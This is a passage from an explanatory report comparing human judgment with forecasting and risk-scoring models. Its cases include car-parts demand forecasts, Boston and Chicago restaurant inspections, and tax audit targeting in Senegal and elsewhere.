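The researchers ranked the parts by earnings, calculated as each part's sales in the previous year multiplied by the profit per unit, and divided them into tenths. Merchants' adjustments clearly raised profit in the top three tenths, which brought in 91 percent of the chain's earnings from these parts. They clearly lowered profit in the two tenths between the 20th and 40th percentiles, near the bottom of the ranking. In the other five tenths, the effect was small or uncertain.

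The researchers calculated that the top 20 percent of parts accounted for 97 percent of the total benefit. If merchants had adjusted only the top 30 percent, the benefit would have been about 7 percent larger than it was with all the parts. That figure is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best groups after seeing the results, but it suggests that merchants could have left most forecasts alone without losing any of the benefit. In practice, they changed the forecasts for about 80 percent of established parts, regardless of how much the parts earned, typically by 13 to 17 percent.

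Only 521 of the parts were new. Merchants' adjustments raised profit much more on these than on established parts, which agrees with the veto experiment. The results for established parts differed more between the two experiments. Adjustments raised profit on high-earning established parts and made no clear difference on low-earning ones. Merchants can therefore raise profit even when the software has years of data, provided the part is important enough for them to look into it.

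The average gain remained positive in all seven of the researchers' alternative analyses, but it may depend on a small number of very profitable cases. When the researchers left out the most extreme 2 percent of profits, the estimate was less than a fifth of the estimates in the analyses that changed only the cost of holding stock.

### Knowledge has to outweigh the noise

The researchers also worked out how much the merchants' adjustments helped the forecasts and how much they scrambled them. Let *ε* be the software's error, its forecast minus true demand, and let *η* be the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the error after the change is:

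var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

If merchants changed forecasts at random, *η* would be unrelated to *ε*, the last term would be zero, and the overall variance would rise by var(*η*). Adjustments help only if they tend to offset the software's errors, which makes the covariance negative. The overall variance falls only if the covariance is below −½ var(*η*).

In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768. If the adjustments had removed only 2,000, the merchants' forecasts would have been worse than the software's, even though the merchants still knew something the software didn't. The staff in an earlier example who caught 8 errors in 30 reversals had the same problem.

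Merchants' changes moved the average forecast by only 0.32 units, so the improvement did not come mainly from adding a little to every forecast. That would have helped if the software was always a little low, and it would have required no knowledge of individual parts.

The researchers compared parts handled by merchants with parts left to the software, but parts can compete for the same money and space. If the merchants' forecasts were generally higher, their parts might take money and space from the others, making the adjustments look better than they were. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) shows that experiments of this kind tend to overstate the effect of a new forecast when it differs from the old one mainly in its average level. When the two differ mainly in their spread, the distortion disappears in large samples. The merchants mostly changed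 the spread, so the distortion is probably small.

### Better forecasts and better profits

The researchers compared the average squared error of the forecasts in each group of parts. A lower figure means a more accurate forecast.

| Parts | Software alone | With merchants' adjustments | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | No |
| High earnings | 2.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
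| Low earnings | 2.18 | 2.69 | No |
| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 | No |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 | No |

For new parts, merchants cut the error by more than half. But changes in profit did not always match changes in accuracy. Adjustments raised profit more for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones, although they did not measurably improve accuracy for either.

The invented car part shows how this can happen. Correcting Store C's forecast from 0.1 to 0.15 makes it exactly right but doesn't affect profit, because the store should not stock the part at either forecast. At Store A, where true demand is 0.6, a merchant who raises the forecast from 0.4 to 0.8 is off by as much as the software was. Her change still earns the chain $2 because it leads the store to stock the part. A forecast error affects profit only if it changes what the store does, and the effect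 is greatest when the part earns a lot.

Most research on adjusting forecasts has measured only accuracy. The best-known example, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. The companies, all based in Britain, were a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, according to an earlier article on the same research, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). The food company's staff adjusted 91 percent of the software's forecasts, while the retailer's adjusted 8 percent, perhaps because its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to get through each week.

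At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments usually helped, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think people make a large change only when they have a strong reason, because a large mistake attracts attention from senior managers. Forecasters often seemed to make small changes to show that they were doing their job.

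Downward adjustments were much more useful than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments at these three companies went in the wrong direction, such as raising a forecast from 600 to 650 when customers then bought 580. The researchers blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

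Upward adjustments at the retailer doubled the average error from 32 to 65 percent, but the forecasters were often entering the stock they wanted rather than the sales they expected. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to have enough stock for a busy week. Changing a forecast to get more stock is the main danger of letting people override a system in this way. Nobody at the company had worked out how much extra stock was worth paying for, and other managers could easily mistake the 550 for a prediction.

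More recent studies have also found limited benefit from forecasters' adjustments. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. It found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports on 30 million forecasts for a European grocery chain. Planners adjusted about 5 percent of them, and only half of those changes helped. Some planners adjusted for weather or discounts that the software had already taken into account.

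The car-parts merchants may have done better because their suppliers gave them information the software didn't have, an advantage that a grocery planner doesn't get from looking at the weather forecast.

The profit experiments are also a reason to be careful with the advice to distrust upward adjustments. If a part earns much more when it sells than it costs to keep, a company that bans upward adjustments could get more accurate forecasts but make less money. The advice still has some value, because every veto in the veto experiment was a bet that a part would sell better than the software predicted, and for older parts those bets lost money on average.

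### When store owners want less stock

*Human in the Loop* (Choi, Forker and colleagues, 2022), a study commissioned by the accountants' association AICPA & CIMA, examined a similar decision at a large American car-parts retailer. The retailer used a model to predict which parts would sell at each store. It supplied nearly half a million different parts, but an average store had room for about 25,000. A handful of people at head office could override the model's choices.

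This may be the retailer that Kesavan and Kushwaha studied. Neither team names the company, but both describe an American car-parts chain with thousands of stores, where head-office staff overrode the software about half the time. According to George Mason University, Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning more experiments with their retailer, so the forecast experiment probably took place there too. All three studies could therefore come from one company, so their agreement on new products should count for less than agreement across three separate companies would.

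In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, the researchers report that managers overrode 48 percent of the recommendations in one product category. The managers made the right decision in 53 percent of all cases. In 38 percent, they overrode the model when they probably should not have, and in about 10 percent they accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

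By these figures, the managers did worse than the article's title suggests. If 38 of every 48 overrides were mistakes, only about 10, or roughly one in five, were right. Without any overrides, the company would have been right in about 81 percent of cases instead of 53.

However, the study judged overrides by the model's own later estimates, not by profit. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024) explains that an override counted as good if it anticipated the change in the model's estimate of the chance that the part would sell within three months. A manager who kept a part for a sound reason that never reached the model's data could get no credit for it.

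The researchers found that overrides were better when the model had little sales history or when demand was volatile. Managers seemed only faintly aware of this. The odds of an override were 10 percent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and about 6 percent higher for parts with volatile demand than for those with steady demand. These differences should have been far larger if managers had saved their overrides for the cases where they had an advantage.

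Sales managers and other generalists made better overrides than specialists whose main job was planning stock. Seniority and years of service made no difference. AICPA & CIMA suggests that generalists did better because they heard more from people outside head office, including the independent owners of some stores.

The same owners also pressured managers to make bad overrides. Managers overrode the model about as often for independent stores as for the company's own. But at independent stores, 37 percent of the overrides removed a part that the model recommended stocking, compared with only 7 percent at company stores. Those removals often lost sales. Managers reported that independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a trick to sell them more parts. Fildes and Goodwin had found that downward changes were usually the better ones, and thought that forecasters based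 them on more realistic expectations, whereas these managers were giving in to the owners' caution.

An owner's caution may be sensible for the owner. If an independent store has to buy a part before selling it, the owner loses money when the part doesn't sell, while the retailer has already been paid. The researchers suggest that the retailer could supply parts on consignment, so that the store pays only for what it sells. Owners would then have less reason to ask for fewer parts, and managers could use what they know about local customers without also having to protect their cash.

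## Do inspectors who depart from a risk list find more violations?

The best evidence on whether inspectors choose better than software is Glaeser and colleagues' study of a 2016 restaurant inspection pilot in Boston. The restaurants that algorithms picked had far more violations than the ones inspectors picked, but inspectors were about half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own.

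### A projected gain of 30 to 50 percent

Boston found its more complex algorithm through a public contest, which Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) describe in *Crowdsourcing City Government*. Contestants had to predict health violations from past inspections and Yelp reviews. More than 700 people signed up, and 23 submitted final algorithms. The researchers tested these on 364 inspections that the city carried out over the next six weeks.

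Boston gives a minor violation, such as a building defect, 1 point. A more serious one, such as fruit flies, counts for 2, and one that could directly cause food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration, counts for 5. Inspectors found violations worth 3,604 points in the 364 inspections. The researchers projected that the city would have found 5,406 points if it had used the winning algorithm to choose the 364 restaurants, and 4,756 with the runner-up. They concluded that a top algorithm could make inspections 30 to 50 percent more productive.

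The algorithms must have picked some restaurants that inspectors didn't visit in those six weeks, or the totals would have been the same. Part of the projected gain therefore came from restaurants that nobody had checked. The projection also assumed that inspectors would follow the algorithms' recommendations.

### Three rankings on one list

The pilot ran from February 1 to March 25, 2016, in four periods of about two weeks. Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, each responsible for at least one of 22 wards. They were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only 40 percent of them, so their choice of restaurants mattered.

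The department ranked the restaurants in three ways:

- Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own wards in the order they intended to visit them.
- A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections.
- The contest's runner-up, a random forest, used past violations and Yelp data. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,001. The city chose it over the winner because it was easier to run in-house.

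Each inspector received a list that mixed the top picks from all three rankings in random order, with instructions to work down it. The lists were much too long, and inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on them. The main analysis in a 2022 draft by Glaeser and colleagues covers the restaurants that at least one ranking placed in its top 20.

| Which rankings had the restaurant in their top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average points at those visited |
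|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or all three | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants that only one algorithm picked had about 5 more points than those that only the inspectors picked, equal to one extra violation of the most serious kind. The simple average did about as well as the random forest, but that comparison is based on only 57 visits, and the true difference could be nearly 4 points in either direction. A department could probably have achieved much of the gain with a spreadsheet of old results, without Yelp or a contest.

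The study's main finding is that algorithms found over 50 percent more violations, but the table implies a lead of more than 70 percent. The difference comes from restaurants that appeared in more than one ranking. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft, counted these restaurants once for each ranking. This gave inspectors credit for the bad restaurants that they and an algorithm both picked, which raised their average to 8.2 points. The algorithms averaged 12.2 and 12.7, a lead of about 50 percent.

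The earlier method is fairer for comparing whole rankings, but the table is more useful for judging overrides because it separates the restaurants only inspectors wanted to visit from those only an algorithm picked.

### What the skipped visits cost

Nearly every inspector favoured their own picks over the algorithms'. Inspectors skipped 70 percent of the restaurants that appeared in more than one ranking, and those they did visit were the worst of all.

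The table allows a rough estimate of how many points inspectors missed by departing from their lists. They found about 2,580 points in the 280 visits it covers. If they had worked down their lists in the random order given, they would have found about 2,890 in the same number of visits, or 12 percent more. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm picked, they would have found about 40 percent more, which is within the range promised in the contest.

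Both estimates assume that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as bad as the ones they visited from the same row of the table.

### The kitchens nobody entered

That assumption fails, and the algorithms' real lead is smaller than it looks, if inspectors visited only the algorithm picks that they already suspected.

Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had visited mainly the restaurants at the top of the algorithms' rankings. On average, the random forest picks that inspectors visited were about one place lower in the random forest ranking than the inspectors' own picks were in the inspectors' ranking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The algorithms' lead was also similar for restaurants near the top and near the bottom of the top 20.

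This check would miss inspectors' suspicions that were unrelated to the rankings. Suppose two cafés are next to each other in an algorithm's ranking, and an inspector goes to the one where she noticed a smell of drains last month. Her choice would make the algorithm look better than it was, but comparing the cafés' positions in the ranking would not show this.

For the distortion to explain the whole lead, the skipped picks would have to average about 5 points, compared with nearly 12 for the visited ones. Inspectors would then have been remarkably good at telling clean restaurants from dirty ones among the algorithms' picks. People with that skill would probably have filled their own rankings with restaurants that averaged more than 6.8 points.

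Glaeser and colleagues also doubt that selective visits explain the whole gap, but they acknowledge that the skipped restaurants may have been much cleaner. To the extent that they were, the inspectors were right to skip them. The pilot therefore provides good evidence that the kitchens the algorithms picked were worse on average, but weaker evidence about how many violations the inspectors missed.

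### Did the inspectors have other reasons?

When city staff asked inspectors after the pilot why they had departed from the lists, the most common answer was that the recommendations ignored distance. Glaeser and colleagues tested this explanation and three others:

- **Travel.** There was often an unvisited algorithm pick closer to the inspector than the restaurant she went to next.
- **Overdue visits.** The inspectors' picks had gone 181 days without an inspection on average, compared with 165 for the simple average's picks and 153 for the random forest's. These differences could be due to chance.
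- **Serious violations.** The algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at all three levels of severity.
- **Popular restaurants.** A dirty kitchen endangers more people if it is busy, but inspectors did not favour restaurants with more Yelp reviews. The ones they visited averaged 141 reviews, and the ones they skipped averaged 158.

The travel result counts against the inspectors' explanation, although someone planning a route for the whole day may sensibly pass a nearby restaurant and return later. The result on overdue visits is less conclusive because the pilot was too small to show whether the gap of two to four weeks was real, though a gap that size would matter to a department that aims to visit every six months.

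The four tests also left out fairness. The 2019 draft reports that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and that some departments worry about targeting them. An inspector who skipped some of these restaurants to avoid a disparity between groups would have had a legitimate reason that the tests could not detect. There is no evidence that any inspector did this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat every missed violation as a mistake.

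The researchers suspect that inspectors mostly relied on their own rules of thumb for where violations occur. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors expected more violations at chains, seafood restaurants, and older or cheaper places. The restaurants inspectors picked had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for the two algorithms' picks, and 10 percent were chains, compared with 4 percent and none. Most of the other differences were small. If this explanation is right, the inspectors were trying to predict where violations would be and did so less well than the algorithms.

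Distrust of algorithms is a less likely explanation, because the department did not mention an algorithm to inspectors. It called the lists a "new way of doing inspections" and said that its data team had added restaurants to the inspectors' own choices. Inspectors reportedly liked the idea of using data, but they knew which restaurants they had ranked themselves, so they could still have been reluctant to follow someone else's advice. Friendships with owners are also unlikely to explain much, because the department moved inspectors to a new ward every two years.

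### How the conclusion changed

In the 2019 version of the paper, the researchers cautioned that their findings did not mean inspectors were making poor decisions, since inspectors might have goals other than finding violations. By the 2022 draft, the researchers had tested several such goals and concluded that overriding the recommendations did not serve them any better.

The final article appeared in 2024 with Hyunjin Kim as first author. In the abstract, Kim and colleagues write that inspectors departed from the recommendations "partly to consider other organizational objectives without improving outcomes". They accept that some of the inspectors' stated motives were real, but find no substantial benefit from the departures. For example, an inspector may skip a restaurant to save travel time and end up driving just as far.

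### What other departments do

The researchers also interviewed inspection departments in other large American cities, 29 of them for the 2022 draft and 55 for the published article. Every department let inspectors decide which places to visit first. The detailed results come from the draft, in which more than 70 percent of departments rated this discretion 4 or 5 out of 5 for importance.

Managers mainly argued that inspectors know things the software doesn't. One said restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, because they get busy and fall behind on hygiene. This is private information, but a department could give the software the team's schedule. Others wanted inspectors to group their visits by area instead of driving across the county, and two said flexibility helped prevent burnout.

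Seven of the 29 departments used data to guide inspections. Those that had tried sophisticated methods had all gone back to simpler ones. The most common reason departments gave for not using an algorithm was that they lacked the data or technical skill. But all 29 had records of past inspections, which were all the data needed for Boston's simple average.

Inspectors who had an algorithm did not always use it. In one department, 14 of 36 inspectors never looked at the recommendations and only 4 used them weekly. Boston experimented with targeted inspections for a few more years, then dropped the programme and went back to setting priorities using only complaints and the required number of visits.

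In a more recent trial in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, officials drew up one food sampling plan without risk scores and another after seeing them (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions*). The same team then tested 100 batches of food under each plan in October 2024. It found 11 unsafe or otherwise noncompliant batches under the plan that used the scores and 9 under the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

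The two plans differed most over fresh-food shops, which the model rated as very low risk. The officials' plan took 23 batches from these shops, while the plan that used the scores took none. Skipping these shops frees up tests for riskier places if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the department will collect no new data from them to correct it.

### Inspectors create the data

Boston's pilot evaluated both the inspectors and the algorithms by the points that inspectors recorded, and the algorithms were trained on earlier records of the same kind. Such records depend partly on who made the visit and when.

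*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) studied 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, a county in Illinois and a county in New Jersey. It compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so neither a strict inspector nor an unusually dirty kitchen could explain the results.

Inspectors recorded about 3 percent fewer violations with each successive visit of the day. They also recorded 5 percent fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel attribute these declines to tiredness and the wish to go home. The establishments' previous results did not support another explanation, that inspectors saved cleaner places for later.

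Each extra violation at one establishment raised the number the inspector recorded at the next by 1.5 percent. If the first establishment had clearly deteriorated since its last inspection, the inspector recorded about 8 percent more violations at the next.

In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if departments could eliminate the effects of the working day and double the carry-over from bad kitchens. That is far too small to explain the gap in Boston, but scheduling can still add noise to a risk score. Averaging a café's past results will remove most of the error if the inspector visits at a different time each time. But if she always leaves the café until last, it will look cleaner than it is at every visit, and a score based on its record will understate its risk.

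### Strict inspectors and Chicago's risk scores

Differences between inspectors caused a much larger problem in Chicago, where the health department began using a model in 2015 to decide which restaurants to inspect first. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) examined the data and code the city had released. The model predicted whether an inspector would record a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard. Six of its 16 inputs identified the group of inspectors associated with the restaurant.

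The city had grouped inspectors by how readily they cited critical violations and named the groups after train lines. Inspectors in the purple group recorded a critical violation at 41 percent of visits, and those in the brown group at about 2 percent. In the model, with everything else equal, having a purple group inspector rather than a brown group one multiplied a restaurant's odds of a critical violation by about 17. A critical or serious violation at the last visit raised the odds by only about a third to a half.

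The gap in citation rates seems to have come mainly from differences between inspectors, not from the purple group covering dirtier restaurants. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) looked at restaurants that more than one group had inspected and found the gap almost unchanged. A low rate doesn't prove that an inspector is careless, since some may prefer to help owners fix a problem on the spot instead of citing them. But a model trained on citations can't separate a restaurant's cleanliness from its inspector's leniency.

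The groups worked in different parts of the city, so the model also created a disparity between neighbourhoods. Singh and colleagues simulated a schedule that put the highest scores first. In the simulation, inspectors found critical violations earlier than average in four of Chicago's nine regions and later in the other five, with a delay of at least ten days in two of those five. Under the original schedule, detection times were nearly equal across the city. The researchers found only small differences by race or income, although they could link restaurants to residents only by location.

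The city's own simulation had predicted that the model would find critical violations about seven days sooner on average. Part of that gain may have been unachievable, because the simulation moved most of the purple group's visits to the start of the schedule. Those inspectors can make only so many visits a day, and the others would have had little to do in the meantime.

Results after the launch did not settle whether the model worked. Violation rates rose for both routine and complaint visits, perhaps because inspectors had become stricter. Kannan and colleagues had reasoned that complaint visits should turn up fewer problems if routine visits were catching them sooner.

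Chicago's director of food protection considered the scores alongside other knowledge and practical constraints before drawing up the schedule. If she moved a brown group restaurant up the list because she knew its usual inspector was lenient, she would be correcting the model. But if that inspector then made the visit and cited nothing, the record would show her override as a mistake.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, one of the best remedies was to have each inspector group keep its usual number of daily visits and use the scores only to order its own restaurants. This reduced the projected gain in speed but removed most of the difference between neighbourhoods. It worked better than retraining the model without inspector group as an input, because other inputs still partly indicated which group covered a restaurant. Boston's pilot had largely avoided the problem by ranking restaurants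 within each ward, which compared each restaurant mainly with others that the same inspectors had visited.

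## When does an inspector's own choice of target beat a score or a rule?

In Boston, the restaurants that algorithms picked had more violations than those inspectors picked. But in a much larger experiment with tax inspectors in Senegal, audits chosen by a risk score detected about half as much evasion as audits the inspectors chose themselves. The score did worse partly because it relied on poor data, and partly because inspectors did not carry out many of the audits it selected.

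### Half the audits for inspectors, half for a score

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. They followed a few rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low sales or a recent audit. The tax authority then let inspectors choose half of the firms in its annual audit programme and used a risk score to choose the other half (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*).

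The programme had two kinds of audit. For a full audit, a team of inspectors goes to the firm and may request information for up to a year. For a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's tax returns at the office, often without the firm knowing.

According to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), inspectors proposed their firms first, without seeing the firms selected by risk score. The researchers then took an equal number of firms from the top of the risk ranking in each tax office. For 2018, this gave 317 full audits, with 16 firms on both lists. They also picked some firms for desk audits at random, and randomly divided these and the desk audits selected by risk score among the inspectors in each office.

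The score eventually combined ten warning signs, according to an earlier version of the study, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022). Four were discrepancies between a firm's tax returns and someone else's records, such as reported sales that were lower than the firm's imports suggested. The other six were anomalies, such as a much lower profit margin than similar firms had. The researchers gave each sign points for its severity, weighted the signs by judgment and added up the points from the past four years. They gave discrepancies more weight because a low margin may only mean the firm had a bad year.

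They chose this simple formula over machine learning so that inspectors could understand it. The authority also had few digital records of past audits for an algorithm to learn from.

Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits selected by the score than audits they had chosen themselves. The score-selected audits also detected 47 percent less evasion and were less cost-effective.

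The estimate of detected evasion has changed a lot. The 2022 version, based on incomplete records, found no clear difference in the amounts, and an earlier abstract of the 2025 paper by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89 percent. World Bank analysts have since reproduced the current results from the code and data in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which confirms the calculations. Still, the large revisions are a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure.

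### Poor targets or unopened files?

An inspector who never starts a recommended audit has overridden the recommendation. The 2022 version counts the audits that inspectors planned and started over three years:

| Who chose the firm | Full audits planned | Full audits started | Desk audits planned | Desk audits started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 533 | 304 | 1,658 | 396 |
| Risk score | 451 | 198 | 1,708 | 300 |
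| Random draw | – | – | 364 | 119 |
| Added outside the plan | – | 419 | – | 2,071 |

(Some firms were on more than one list.)

Inspectors started 57 percent of the full audits they had chosen themselves and 44 percent of those selected by the score. For desk audits, the gap was less than 2 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as the year and the tax office. A shortage of time can't fully explain why listed audits weren't started, since the authority also carried out 419 full audits that were on neither list.

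Firm size explains some of inspectors' reluctance to audit the firms selected by the score. Inspectors preferred large firms, and the firms they chose reported 50 to 80 percent more revenue than those selected by the score. But at almost every firm size, they were less likely to start the score's audits than their own. In a 2024 seminar abstract, Brockmeyer reported that the firms' recorded characteristics could not explain the difference. Inspectors may have known something about these firms that was not in the data, or they may simply have preferred their own cases.

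By a rough calculation, carrying out the score's audits at the same rate as the inspectors' own would close about half the gap in what the two lists produce. The calculation assumes that inspectors carry out 57 of every 100 audits they choose and 40 of every 100 the score chooses. If every completed audit found the same amount, the score's list would produce 30 percent less than the inspectors' list. For it to produce 47 percent less, its completed audits must also find about a quarter less each.

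This assumes that the 47 percent covers all planned audits, including those never carried out. If it covers only completed audits, the uncompleted ones explain none of it. Either way, the score would still have done worse than inspectors' own choices if inspectors had carried out the same share of audits from each, unless the firms they skipped were unusually large evaders. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* calls implementation the main bottleneck in Senegal, which seems to understate the problem with the firms the score selected.

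Inspectors may also have put less work into audits of firms the score had selected. In the 2019 programme, they spent an average of 41 days on cases they had chosen themselves and 19 on the score's cases. Smaller firms probably take less time to audit, so the difference doesn't prove that inspectors were careless. The researchers marked the score's cases and the random ones as "New methods" in the inspectors' spreadsheets. They would have had to hide how each firm was chosen to separate the two explanations.

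### Firms with no paper trail

The 2022 version suggests that the score worked better when a firm's returns could be checked against outside records, including customs data and payments from the state. Such records were available for only about 28 percent of taxpayers.

Full audits chosen by the score were about 10 percentage points more likely to uncover evasion than those chosen by inspectors when the firm had outside records, but about 11 points less likely when it had none. Inspectors' reluctance followed the same pattern. They were 17 points less likely to start one of the score's full audits when the firm had no outside records, but only about 1 point less likely when it had them.

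Inspectors therefore rejected the score's recommendations mostly where those recommendations were weakest. They may have recognised those cases as poor targets, or avoided them because an audit is harder without documents. This pattern is only suggestive because the 2022 records are incomplete.

A better algorithm would not have solved the problem of missing data, because it would still have had nothing to analyze for a firm without customs records. The 2025 paper estimates that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. While designing the score, the researchers tried a random forest, and it predicted past evasion about as accurately as their simple formula.

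Giving inspectors more data didn't help much either. For some randomly chosen desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the main warning signs or a spreadsheet of the firm's records. In the 2022 results, inspectors were slightly more likely to start these audits but no more likely to uncover evasion.

In the same results, the desk audits that inspectors added during the year did worst. They were about 21 percentage points less likely to uncover evasion than the desk audits inspectors had planned, compared with about 8 points less likely for those chosen by the score and 15 for those chosen at random. Some of the added audits may have been routine checks that nobody expected to turn up evasion. But if they were meant to catch evaders, inspectors chose worse than random selection when they added cases during the year, though they beat the score when they had to propose a list in advance.

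### A lottery for polluters

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) also compares discretion with random choice, in inspections of industrial polluters in Gujarat, India. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied with pollution rules only slightly better. The researchers suspected that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants.

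When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on a few. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of enforcement, then simulated different ways of choosing plants. They estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In a 2014 draft, they had estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as a normal one, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

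This comparison is between discretion and a rule that ignores everything known about a plant, so it doesn't show that the regulator would have outperformed a predictive model. Boston's restaurant inspectors might have outperformed random selection too.

The regulator chose targets better than the lottery did, even though the researchers found that it knew little about how much individual plants polluted. For example, suppose that 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters. A random visit reaches one of them 10 percent of the time. A regulator that reaches one on 30 percent of its visits does three times as well, but 70 percent of its visits still go to other plants. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions, and the measurements could also be used to build a predictive model.

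### Where models came out ahead

Johnson, Levine and Toffel reached the opposite conclusion about workplace safety inspections in the United States. In their simulation, choosing workplaces by predicted injuries did better than the agency's actual practice. Injuries are easier to predict than tax evasion because employers have to record serious ones whether or not an inspector visits. Evasion usually enters the records only after an audit, so a model's data on it come mainly from firms that inspectors chose.

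A simulation of this kind assumes that inspectors visit every workplace on the list. If they carried out 40 percent of the inspections the model selected and 57 percent of those they selected themselves, as in the calculation for Senegal, each completed inspection from the model's list would have to achieve over 40 percent more for the two lists to achieve the same total.

Another estimate depends on the same assumption. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used data on the tax returns and audits of all Italy's sole proprietors. They estimated that replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. To reach 38 percent, the replacements would have to find, on average, at least 3.8 times as much evasion as the average existing audit, so the algorithm would have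 to identify some very large evaders whom the authority had missed. Because the other 90 percent of audits would stay the same, the estimate supports using a model to replace only officials' weakest choices.

*Intelligent taxation and AI* gives a similar example from customs inspections in Paraguay. With an algorithm, the share of inspected shipments in which officials found fraud rose from 18 to 73 percent, while the number of full inspections fell by about 70 percent. For every 100 inspections that found 18 cases of fraud under the old system, officials made about 30 under the new one and found about 22 cases. Most of the benefit therefore came from sparing honest importers an inspection.

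The International Growth Centre reports that a model accurately identified "ghost firms", fake suppliers that sell fraudulent deductions, in an Indian state, but that the state's tax authority didn't collect significantly more tax. Some of what the model flagged was not a violation the authority could act on, and the audit teams lacked the resources to follow up.

An agency also can't work out where an inspection will do the most good just by predicting who breaks a rule. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) bases its targeting of tax audits in Pakistan on three estimates: the tax an audit recovers immediately, its effect on what the taxpayer pays in later years, and its cost. A large evader who hides money well may be a worse target than a smaller one who will pay properly for years after a single audit.

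### What officials know

Senegalese officials did less well at another task, valuing property in Dakar for tax. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found in *Discretion versus algorithms* that an algorithm did better than the officials, mainly because their knowledge was limited.

In one test described by the World Bank, officials estimated an expensive property's rent from a picture. On average, they placed a property from the top fifth of the market in the middle fifth. The researchers thought officials' discretion might have some advantages in another part of the market, where the model made mistakes because it lacked important information.

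The two tasks required different knowledge. Senegal's tax inspectors tend to specialise in a sector or an area, so they may learn which firms do more business than they report. An official who seldom deals with expensive houses has less chance to learn their rents, which an algorithm can estimate from other properties. Working in a place for years gives someone useful local knowledge only if the work exposes them to the relevant facts.

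Knowledge of the staff can be useful as well as knowledge of the targets. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied environmental enforcement in Peru, where an automated system replaced managers in assigning cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. An agency could add experience and complexity to its software, but only after someone noticed that managers were considering them.

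### Hiding from a known formula

Inspectors can trust a simple formula more easily, but firms can also learn it more easily. In Senegal, researchers gave inspectors a note listing the score's warning signs and presented the method at a workshop. If that information reached taxpayers, a firm with an unusually low profit margin could report a margin closer to its competitors' and still hide part of its income.

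Outside records limit this kind of evasion but don't end it. A firm can't easily change what customs officers recorded about its imports, but it can exaggerate costs that nobody else reports. The 2022 version cites two earlier studies in which firms responded to new outside records by moving their evasion to items that were harder to check. A score based on such records could become less accurate as firms adapt to it.

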